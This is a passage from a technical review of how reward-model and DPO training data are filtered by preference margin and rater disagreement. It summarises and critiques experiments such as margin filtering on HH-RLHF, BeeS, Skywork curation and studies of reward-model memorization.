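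Zhang and colleagues trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for every response. They assumed that a rater reports a tie if the perceived difference is under 0.5, a slight preference if it is from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if it is above 1.5. Fixing these limits lets the model use the strength of each vote. If two responses have equal means and the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of raters should report a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, 13% should report a tie, about 31% should significantly prefer the first response, and about 31% should significantly prefer the second.

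On MultiPref, this model had the same accuracy as the majority-label model (66.4% against 66.3%) and an AUROC of 0.615 for finding divided pairs. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the full distribution of ratings did better at finding them, with an AUROC of 0.648, but was about two points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model. Both AUROCs are only modestly better than guessing, so anyone who used such a model to remove divided pairs would also lose many pairs on which people agree.

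Fang and colleagues fix the scale with their two quality bars instead of vote strengths. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low bar and a 16% chance of passing the high one, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

Without the bars, the variance model did about as well as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With bars based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's judgments, accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4% for MultiPref and 83.8% for HelpSteer3. On PPE-Preference, accuracy was 58.2% for MultiPref, a point below soft labels, and 61.4% for HelpSteer3, half a point above them.

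The gains are hard to attribute to a better account of disagreement, because the bars bring in quality judgments from a much stronger model, which could improve accuracy by themselves. The bars also come from a single score per response, so they don't show how much people differ. The predicted spread did help in choosing answers. When Fang and colleagues chose among several answers by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises a wide spread, the chosen answers scored higher with the separate reward model.

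*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a more flexible model that assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, so the distribution for one response can have several peaks. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this method beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. But its training data came mainly from UltraFeedback and a Skywork collection, which supply one label per pair, so the result is little evidence that the peaks would match real groups of raters.

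Khorasani and colleagues estimate noise for each prompt instead of each response, and use the estimates in DPO. Most HelpSteer3 prompts have only one pair of responses, and they show that a single comparison is not enough to determine a prompt's noise level. They therefore train one small network on data from all prompts to predict the noise level from the prompt. In a test on 800 prompts, a reward model preferred responses from the model trained with learned noise levels over those from a model trained with a constant level in 57.7% of comparisons. They caution that the estimates may reflect other errors in the models used to fit them, as well as disagreement among raters.

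### What more votes would cost

Measuring the split on each pair directly would take far more votes than any of these datasets has. The 97 and 35 votes that Lin and colleagues calculated for a ten-point error assume 95% confidence, but much lower standards still require a dozen or more.

| True vote share | 95% confidence | 85% confidence | 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 votes | 52 | 34 |
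| 60% | 93 | 50 | 32 |
| 90% (or 10%) | 35 | 19 | 12 |

For 10,000 evenly split pairs, the highest standard would require 970,000 votes, or 97 each, while MultiPref has about 40,000 in total. Even 93 votes on a 60–40 pair would only just establish a majority, because the margin of error extends down to 50%.

A developer who wants only a calibrated reward model does not need a precise estimate of how raters split on each pair. One vote on each of 100 similar pairs provides about as much information about the average split as 100 votes on one pair, and covers more prompts. Extra votes make more sense for a test set, or for pairs on which the first few raters strongly disagree.

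Asking raters how strongly they feel helps distinguish a near tie from a split between two groups with firm opposing views, and it adds only one question to each judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest repeating a small subset of items. This adds little work, as the memory study collected only 75 repeats on top of 972 judgments.

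## What filtering does to reward models

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues scored the HH-RLHF training pairs with ten reward models and sorted them by mean signed margin. They then split the pairs into ten equal groups of about 15,000 and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model on each group.

| Pairs, from lowest margin to highest | Mean margin | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
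|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below zero | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | Around zero | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Positive | Clearly better than guessing |
| Top 10% | Strongly positive | Good, but not the best |

Swapping the labels in the two lowest groups made them useful training data. Wang and colleagues concluded that the dataset contains incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs, and that only the normal pairs are of much use for training a reward model with their original labels.

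The result for the lowest groups doesn't prove that their labels are mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model trained on all their labels favours short answers, so sorting by signed margin puts every label that favours a long answer at the bottom. A new model trained on that bottom group learns to favour long answers and matches only 40% of held-out labels, even though no rater made an error.

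Training on the middle groups alone also understates what they can add to other data. Balanced pairs, such as those that trade accuracy against brevity, teach a new model almost nothing, because it starts without weighting either feature and evenly split votes don't change that. They become informative only once the model has learned from other pairs that both features matter.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing a real filter when they built up the training set in order of margin. When they started with the lowest-margin pairs, they needed a large amount of good data to overcome the damage from those pairs. When they started with the highest-margin pairs, accuracy did not decline with longer training as long as they left out the suspect pairs. Later researchers have compared whole filtered datasets with random subsets of the same size and also tested the resulting language models.

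### Keeping the widest margins

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs and used it to compute each pair's absolute margin. They then made subsets by keeping the pairs with the widest margins, from 40% to 90% of the total, while holding the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs constant. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it to tune a language model with reinforcement learning. The win rates below are the percentage of 512 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to the dataset's chosen response.

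| Base model | SFT only | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% kept) | 69.9% (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% kept) | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% kept) | 75.0% (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned with DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% (90% kept) | 73.6% (60% kept) |

For the experiment in the last row, Lin and colleagues filtered by the absolute implicit margin of a DPO model trained on the full dataset, using no separate reward model.

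Filtered subsets beat random ones of the same size at nearly every cut-off for all three base models. The exact gains are less certain, because each subset figure is the best result from several cut-offs. With 512 prompts, the sampling error on a difference between two win rates is two to three points. Mistral also did 4.5 points better with a random 60% of the data than with all of it. Deleting pairs at random has no obvious benefit, so this gap roughly shows how much results vary by chance. The gains of about ten points for Llama 2 and Mistral are therefore convincing, but the five-point gain for OpenLLaMA is not.

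Win rates generally fell again when the filter kept less than 50–60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the most clear-cut pairs teach too simple a preference. OpenLLaMA was an exception and did best at 40%, the smallest share they tried. When they reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models' accuracy dropped below 50%. The small-margin group may also contain mislabelled pairs that the scoring model had trained on, so near ties may not be the only cause of the drop.

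#### Higher confidence, same accuracy

Filtering the training data left the reward models' accuracy at ranking held-out pairs about the same at every cut-off, but it raised the average probability they gave to the recorded choice. Lin and colleagues call this average calibrated accuracy and treat its rise as confirmation that small-margin data do harm.

This measure can rise without any improvement in the reward model. For example, two reward models could rank the same 70% of test pairs correctly and differ only in the size of their scores.

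| Size of every margin | Accuracy | Average probability of the recorded choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 58% | 0.61 |
| 1.70 | 70% | 64% | 0.68 |

The first model is well calibrated, since a margin of 0.85 means 70% confidence and it is right 70% of the time. The second is also right 70% of the time but is 85% confident. It does better on the measure that Lin and colleagues use and worse on the ordinary loss. Deng and colleagues argue that filtering inflates the learned reward, which would also raise confidence without improving accuracy.

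Inflated rewards could also explain part of the gain in win rate. Unless the training code rescales them, they act like a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model. A filtered reward model might therefore produce a better language model simply because training moves it further from the reference model. Comparing the reward models at several penalty strengths would show how much of the gain comes from better rankings.

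### Keeping the narrowest margins

Qi and colleagues did almost the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins. They computed these margins using two versions of an existing Llama 3 model, from before and after its preference training. They used the selected pairs to train reward models based on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and, separately, to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO. The table gives total scores on RewardBench for the reward models and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the DPO models.

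| Dataset | Reward model: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Reward models trained on the selected tenth of the pairs beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but trailed those trained on all the data on three. The paper says its published totals are plain averages of the four category scores, but they are not. Plain averages would put the selected tenth ahead of the full data on every dataset except Skywork.

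Beating a random subset is weak evidence that small margins in particular help. Qi and colleagues also tested three other ways of choosing a tenth of the data: taking text that is hard to compress, taking examples unlike one another, and using a version of Gao and colleagues' method, which favours easy pairs. All three beat the random subset on every dataset in the reward model test. Compared with the best of these alternatives, choosing small margins gained 2.3 points on Skywork but only 0.4 each on SHP and UltraFeedback, and it lost 0.9 on RLHFlow.

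The Skywork scores by category show what the total hides.

| Skywork training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.845 | 0.614 |
| Random 10% | 0.866 | 0.643 | 0.778 | 0.634 |
| All pairs | 0.860 | 0.689 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

With the selected pairs, the score on Chat-Hard, the benchmark's set of difficult chat comparisons, was nine points higher than with the full data and almost 14 points higher than with the random tenth. The Reasoning score fell by 22 points, mostly because there was less data, since the random tenth also lost 20 points. But the selected pairs did worse on Reasoning than random ones for three of the four datasets, so the gain on chat does not seem to carry over to mathematics and code.

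#### Prior cleaning and the lowest margins

The Skywork data had already been carefully selected. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the collection, describes curating high-quality preference pairs as its particular focus. In such a dataset, a low margin is less likely than usual to indicate a wrong label and more likely to indicate a difficult comparison, which may be why the method worked best there.

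When Qi and colleagues kept only the lowest 5% of SHP, a less selective dataset, the RewardBench total was 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the lowest 10% and a peak of 71.1 for the lowest 15%. Five percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that scored 73.3, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the low score. The lowest 5% are also the pairs whose labels conflict most with the scorer's ratings, and adding the next 5% may have diluted the wrong labels among them.

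The selected Skywork responses were about 7% longer than average, which also suggests that the subset isn't made up only of near ties. An implicit margin is a sum over all the words of a response, so long responses tend to have margins far from zero in either direction. A filter that picked out margins near zero would probably favour short responses.

Selecting small-margin pairs looks more useful for DPO. The selected tenth did about as well as the full data or better on all four datasets, and 1 to 2.5 points better on Skywork and RLHFlow. But on Skywork a random tenth also beat the full data by 1.5 points, so more than half of the gain there came without selecting by margin. Qi and colleagues suggest that their method suits DPO better because it measures difficulty with DPO's own implicit reward.

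### What developers discard and repair

Meta removed close pairs when it trained Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators marked each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO models only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses and added clear comparisons. Meta evidently considered the filter worthwhile, but it did not publish a comparison with and without the discarded pairs, so we can't tell how much the filter helped.

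The same report describes a filter that worsened benchmark results, though on data for supervised fine-tuning. Meta used earlier Llama 3 models to grade coding examples for correctness and style, and kept only those with a perfect score. This hurt results mainly because rejecting an answer also removed its prompt, and a disproportionate number of the removed prompts were challenging. Meta recovered the loss by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

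#### Skywork's recovered pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Their main automatic filter used only the sign of the margin, keeping any pair in which their current best reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%. A group of language models judged the other pairs again, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. A second filter required agreement with a "gold" reward model trained only on pairs that people had verified.

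Liu and colleagues also tried to recover discarded pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows average benchmark scores from an early version of the project, for a reward model trained on the starting data and on the data after eight rounds of collection.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
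| Same, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, plus swapped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Swapping pairs added four points with human guidance but only 0.3 points without it. The swapped pairs therefore contained useful comparisons, and removing them permanently would have discarded information as well as noise.

The difference is probably due to how often the swaps were right. Liu and colleagues had people check a sample of the automatic decisions. When an older Skywork reward model made the decisions, people agreed with 57% of its swaps. Adding a second, larger model raised the figure only to 60%. With the best and gold reward models together, people agreed with 92% of the swaps and with 86% of the labels left unchanged.

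These experiments deal more with contradicted labels than with near ties. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which response was better, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in phrasing. But they did not test that step separately, so their results provide little evidence about whether removing near ties helps.

They also searched for hard pairs. In each round, they tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for similar examples. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight new ones. For each pair it got right, they retrieved four if its confidence was 55% and one if it was 95%. Language models that had seen related human judgments then gave the retrieved pairs new labels. This approach focuses more on the model's weak spots without assuming that the existing labels there are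 right.

*Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which presents a reward model for images and text, describes another kind of repair. After discarding pairs of equal quality, the developers had GPT-4o write a new chosen response for the remaining pairs with minimal score differences. This keeps the prompt and widens the gap, but it replaces a comparison of two similar answers with one between GPT-4o's answer and another model's, which a reward model may learn to judge from style alone.

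### Which labels a reward model memorizes

One argument for removing contested pairs is that a large model can memorize each arbitrary vote. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this directly. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping random subsets of a dataset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of five. They then calculated

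memorization = average probability of the recorded choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not.

If models trained on a pair give its label a probability of 0.9 and models not trained on it give 0.5, the score is 0.4. The study used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and two human preference datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000 pairs). A smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

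The models mostly memorized pairs with wide margins. When people had rated the chosen response far above the other, models trained on the pair came to assign its label a very high probability, while models not trained on it raised that probability only a little. Both groups of models assigned middling probabilities to pairs about politically charged topics, where the better answer depends on the reader's views. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules from the clear pairs and memorize the difficult ones.

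The PRISM result may partly reflect the training loss, which used the raters' scores and could have pushed the model to separate wide-margin pairs further. In COMMUNITY, the loss did not include the margin, which the researchers estimated afterwards from other users' judgments. The margin was a dominant predictor there too, so the pattern isn't just a product of that loss. Each held-out estimate comes from only five models, so the scores for single pairs are noisy.

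Reward models did memorize one kind of pair that a filter is likely to target. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorization scores often had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models had learned that longer answers usually win, so a model that had not seen such a pair tended to prefer the rejected response. A filter based on signed margins or validation loss would therefore flag the pair. Some of these labels may be careless, but others must come from people who wanted a one-word answer. Removing all these pairs would remove the evidence that shorter answers are sometimes better.

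The identity of the model that wrote each response was the strongest predictor of memorization in PRISM. The reward models learned to associate certain models' styles with winning, and memorized cases where a usually weaker model won. This makes the Skywork-VL repair riskier, because many of its chosen responses come from the same model.

Repeated training on the same pairs can change which labels a model memorizes. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined. One pass through their training set takes about 4,800 steps at their batch size, so the decline began around when pairs started to repeat. By about 10,000 steps, the model gave nearly all pairs a probability near 0 or 1, which must have included many that had looked close.

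When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 10% of pairs with the highest margins, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Label smoothing, which moves the target for each label away from certainty, helped considerably. As with soft labels, the model can't keep lowering its loss by pushing the two scores further apart. Smoothing made almost no difference for pairs with margins near zero.

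### Accuracy, calibration and the tuned language model

A filter can improve a reward model on one test and leave it unchanged, or make it worse, on another. Accuracy on held-out pairs is the most common test, but held-out labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels. Wang and colleagues therefore used three versions of their validation set: one with the original labels, one with new labels from GPT-4, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed. Ordinary training did best on the original labels. Models trained after correcting or softening suspect labels performed more consistently across the three versions and better overall.

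Suppose raters wrongly choose the longer answer in 10% of pairs. A reward model with the correct preferences scores 90% on these labels, while one that has also learned the raters' mistakes could score 100%. Correcting those mistakes would therefore appear to lower accuracy by ten points. A model doesn't score higher by learning random errors, but such errors still limit accuracy and shrink the measured difference between good and bad models.

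Overall accuracy can also hide a trade-off between clear and close pairs. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that a loss term that required wider score gaps for stronger preferences made Meta's reward model more accurate on clearly different responses. A larger version of the term raised accuracy further on those pairs but lowered it on pairs of similar responses. A margin filter also shifts training towards clear pairs, so accuracy should be reported separately for each margin level. The choice of benchmark also matters. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to seven newer benchmarks.

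Calibration can reveal overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. But a well-calibrated reward model is not necessarily useful, since one that always predicts 50% can be perfectly calibrated on randomly ordered responses.

The result of training a language model on the reward depends on how the reward model ranks the answers that the language model is likely to write. Suppose a language model writes bad, good and slightly better answers equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 3 and 3.2. One reward model learns these values, while another gives both the good and the slightly better answers a 3. If nine-tenths of the test pairs include a bad answer, the first reward model is 100% accurate and the second is 95% accurate, counting ties as half correct. After RLHF with β at 0.1, the language model writes the slightly better answer 88% of the time if trained on the first reward model,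 but only 50% if trained on the second. Close comparisons therefore have a large effect on which answers the language model writes, although the average true reward differs by less than 0.1 in this example.

Wang and colleagues also used their reward models in this last stage, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The language model's drift accelerated late in training and fluctuated sharply with the ordinary reward model, but grew steadily with reward models trained on corrected or softened labels. GPT-4 then compared the language models' answers to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The models trained with the improved reward models gave clearly better answers to the harmful prompts, but the gains on ordinary prompts were smaller.

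## What filtering does to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so filtering its training pairs directly changes the language model's answers. Deng and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on this, using a method they call BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection). It scores every pair on two margins and trains only on the highest-scoring pairs.

### How BeeS scores a pair

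The external margin comes from a Skywork reward model, and the implicit margin from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model before and after DPO on 2,000 random pairs. BeeS clips each margin m to a range from L to U and rescales it to a probability,

p = (m − L) / (U − L),

then combines the two probabilities as

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If one source gives a pair 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the combined value is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. On a large dataset, that is probably too low to put the pair in the top tenth.

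The rescaling makes the filter stricter than it looks. Deng and colleagues set L to −2 and U near the largest margins in the dataset. If U is 8, the values 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to margins of 7 and 0. A tie on one source therefore counts as evidence against the label, whereas under Bradley–Terry it would become 0.5 and leave the other source's verdict unchanged. A margin of −2 or less becomes a probability of 0, which rules the pair out unless the other source is at its maximum.

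### Wide, near-zero and contradicted margins

Deng and colleagues tested which pairs help by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on different sets of 2,000 pairs. For each kind of margin, they discarded extreme outliers, then took pairs from the top of the ranking, pairs with margins between −1 and 1, and pairs from the bottom. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4. For UltraFeedback, they used the original AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model and does not correct for answer length.

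| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random | 82.9% | 46.5% | 84.3% |
| External margin, highest | 91.2% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| External margin, near zero | 73.3% | 42.0% | 76.5% |
| External margin, lowest | 25.8% | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Implicit margin, highest | 89.8% | 30.8% | 92.3% |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 77.1% | 43.0% | 81.3% |
| Implicit margin, lowest | 37.0% | 19.8% | 32.0% |
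| BeeS, highest | 91.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| All pairs | 81.0% | 36.8% | 92.0% |

Near-zero pairs did worse than random ones in all six comparisons, though three of the differences are small enough to be chance. On UltraFeedback with external margins, training on near-zero pairs scored about 10 points lower than training on random ones, and training on the pairs that the reward model contradicted most scored 57 points lower. In this dataset, contradicted labels therefore seem to do most of the harm, while near ties mainly waste a limited budget. The table has no result for the model before DPO, so it's unclear whether the near-zero pairs improved it at all. Pang and colleagues found that difficult pairs still help when used for SFT.

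The 57-point drop may overstate how many of those labels are wrong. GPT-4's ratings determined the UltraFeedback labels, and GPT-4 also judged the answers. If the chosen responses in the contradicted pairs tend to be short, training on them would produce short answers, which this version of AlpacaEval penalises.

#### When one scorer is not enough

Each single margin failed on at least one dataset. On TL;DR, the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave a win rate of 30.8%, well below that of random pairs. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the highest external margins did no better than random pairs, which Deng and colleagues attribute to that kind of data being out of distribution for the reward model. BeeS was best or close to best on all three datasets. It beat the better single margin by 17 points on TL;DR, but did no better than the full dataset on HH-RLHF.

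Deng and colleagues also tried a third score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which measures how much a prompt helps a model predict a response. They subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and again selected the top, middle and bottom pairs. The top pairs gave win rates of 1.8% on TL;DR and 11.3% on HH-RLHF. The bottom pairs worked best for TL;DR, but the middle pairs worked best for the other two datasets, so a developer would not know which pairs to keep in a new dataset.

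#### Harmful alone, harmless in the mix

Poor results from training only on near ties don't show that removing them from a full dataset helps. BeeS also removes contradicted pairs and tens of thousands of ordinary ones, and Deng and colleagues did not test these removals separately.

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026), a study of human disagreement, comes closer to a separate test. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-4o to classify social media posts as sexist or not. Six annotators had labelled each post. The majority's label became the chosen response, and the opposite label became the rejected one. The researchers ranked pairs mostly by how much the annotators agreed, and measured results with F1, a classification score where 1 is perfect.

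| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.724 |
| 3–3 splits only | 665 | 0.653 |
| Most reliable 30% | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Most reliable half | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All | 5,536 | 0.821 |

Training only on evenly split posts made the model worse than no training. But those posts make up 12% of the full dataset, and the model trained on all of it did as well as the one trained on the most reliable 30%. The model trained on a random half, which presumably had a similar share of split posts, was statistically tied with both. So the split pairs did no measurable harm when mixed with enough clear pairs, and removing them saved compute without improving the classifier.

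Tie-breaking may also explain the damage from the split pairs alone. A 3–3 vote has no majority, so some rule must have supplied the label. If that rule always favoured the same answer, the model would learn to overuse that answer. These results may not carry over to open-ended chat, because sexism detection has only two possible answers.

### Keeping a tenth of the data

For their main test, Deng and colleagues kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on them. The base version had only been through SFT, while the Instruct version had been through Meta's full training. They repeated the test on Llama-UltraFeedback, which has the same prompts, but Llama 3 Instruct wrote five answers to each and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

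| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 22.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Low-Gap 10% | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Highest external margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Highest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
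| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

BeeS beat the full dataset in all four columns. Deng and colleagues report a gain of around 4 points, which is right for the raw win rate, but the length-corrected gain ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 points. These are single runs on 805 questions, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance, though four gains in the same direction are more convincing than one. On the original UltraFeedback, the implicit margin alone did almost as well as the combination.

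The "Low-Gap" row complicates the case for wide margins. Deng and colleagues included these pairs, whose two responses have nearly the same IFD score, to test the idea that hard pairs with similar responses are the most useful. They beat random pairs in three of the four columns, by 5.5 points for the Instruct model on UltraFeedback. In that setting, they also beat the pairs with the highest external margins and nearly matched the full dataset. On Llama-UltraFeedback, they beat the full dataset by 2.6 points for the Instruct model but had no notable advantage for the base model.

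This may be because the Instruct model already avoids obviously bad answers and gains more from finer comparisons. This explanation would also fit Qi and colleagues' finding that DPO works better on pairs with small implicit margins than on random pairs. But two responses can have the same IFD score and still differ greatly in quality, so Low-Gap pairs are not necessarily near ties.

#### Larger models and other losses

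Deng and colleagues then tested the filter on three other Instruct models, again keeping 6,000 pairs.

| Model | Before DPO | All pairs | BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.1% | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 39.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% |

The length-controlled gain is large for the two smaller models and close to zero for the largest, a 14-billion-parameter model, though that model's raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. Deng and colleagues tested nothing larger, so it is unclear whether the benefit fades with scale or this model is an exception. The same subset also helped with three alternatives to the DPO loss (IPO, KTO and SLiC), and with IPO it beat the full dataset by more than 12 points.

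#### A risk of training on wide margins

The strength of the penalty, β, affects how well training on a small subset works. When Deng and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01, wide-margin pairs kept their influence for longer, and training on 3,000 selected pairs worked as well as training on the full dataset, which was twenty times as large.

The same setting could also damage a model. After two passes over 6,000 pairs selected by external or implicit margin, Llama 3 and Mistral answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. With β at 0.01, this change gives an implicit margin of 0.01 × 3,000 = 30, so the model's implied probability of the recorded choice is practically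 1. A more mixed dataset would have had more conflicting labels, which would have limited the margins. A lower learning rate or stopping after the first pass prevented the problem.

### Filtering fresh answers

In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers in every round, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt become the next training pairs. These pairs all have wide margins on that reward model, so a filter could be redundant. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and used BeeS to keep 5,000 pairs per round.

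After the third round, the filtered run of the base model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.3%, compared with 29.0% for the unfiltered run. For the Instruct model, the figures were 48.5% and 44.5%. In the first round, however, the base model's win rate was about a percentage point lower with the filter than without it. The filter also saves less compute than it might appear to, because the model still has to write all 100,000 answers and the reward model has to score them. This took about three and a half hours per round on the hardware used.

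An outside comparison was less favourable to BeeS. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used BeeS to filter existing pairs before adding fresh answers, and compared this approach with plain online DPO.

| Model and test | BeeS plus fresh answers | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 39.5% | 38.0% |
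| Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 37.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 49.3% | 53.7% |

Yang and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had little reason to tune BeeS as carefully as its inventors did. Their setup also differs from the iterative one. Still, Qwen's deficit of almost ten points on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that filtering old pairs is a poor substitute for training on more of the model's own current answers.

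Selecting unlabelled pairs by margin seems to help even less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. They selected the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins, and used a judge model to label those pairs. This method gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle.

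BeeS has an advantage here because it runs after labelling, so it can exclude a pair whose label looks wrong. The selection method of Oh and colleagues did have the benefit of keeping training stable with Gemma 2B. Some runs on random pairs collapsed, and average scores on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with two of the judges.

### Filters that remove less

An earlier approach, from 2024, measured whether a pair contains anything a model can use. Usable information is the number of bits by which an input improves a given kind of model's prediction. For a single pair, it is

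PVI = log₂ g′(label, given the prompt and both responses) − log₂ g(label, given nothing),

where PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and g′ and g are the probabilities that the two trained models give to the recorded label. If the two labels are equally common, g is 0.5. A pair on which g′ is 0.8 then has 0.68 bits, and one on which g′ is 0.3 has −0.74 bits. The value is negative exactly when the model puts the recorded choice below 50%, so dropping pairs with negative PVI amounts to a cut-off of zero on a signed margin.

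In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) computed these values with a small model, T5-base, used them to filter the pairs, and ran DPO on Mistral 7B with the rest. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the filter reduced 43,000 pairs to 35,000. The tuned model gave the chosen response the higher probability on 64.6% of test pairs, up from 60.4% without filtering. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 60.7%. Filtering raised the implicit reward's accuracy by less than a percentage point.

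On UltraFeedback, the filter removed nearly half the pairs but changed the results little. The first measure rose by half a point and the second fell by more than one. The small effect is unsurprising because T5-base extracted only 0.025 bits per pair, where perfect prediction would give 1 bit, and a scorer barely better than guessing removes pairs almost at random. When the researchers split UltraFeedback into five groups by PVI and trained on each, the middle and upper-middle groups produced the most accurate rewards and the lowest group produced the least accurate. None of these tests measured the quality of the model's answers.

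They also filtered SHP by response length instead of preference strength, removing every pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other. This left 110,000 of 199,000 pairs. Accuracy barely changed, but the tuned model's average answer shrank from 109 words to 57.

#### Removing pairs that training pushes backwards

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) treat contradicted pairs and near ties separately in *RMO* (Reward Margin Optimization). They first train a proxy model on the full dataset, compare its margins with the original model's, and remove any pair whose margin started negative and fell further. Training on a pair's own label raises its margin, so a fall suggests that training on other pairs lowered it by more. A label that reflects a minority taste could produce the same pattern.

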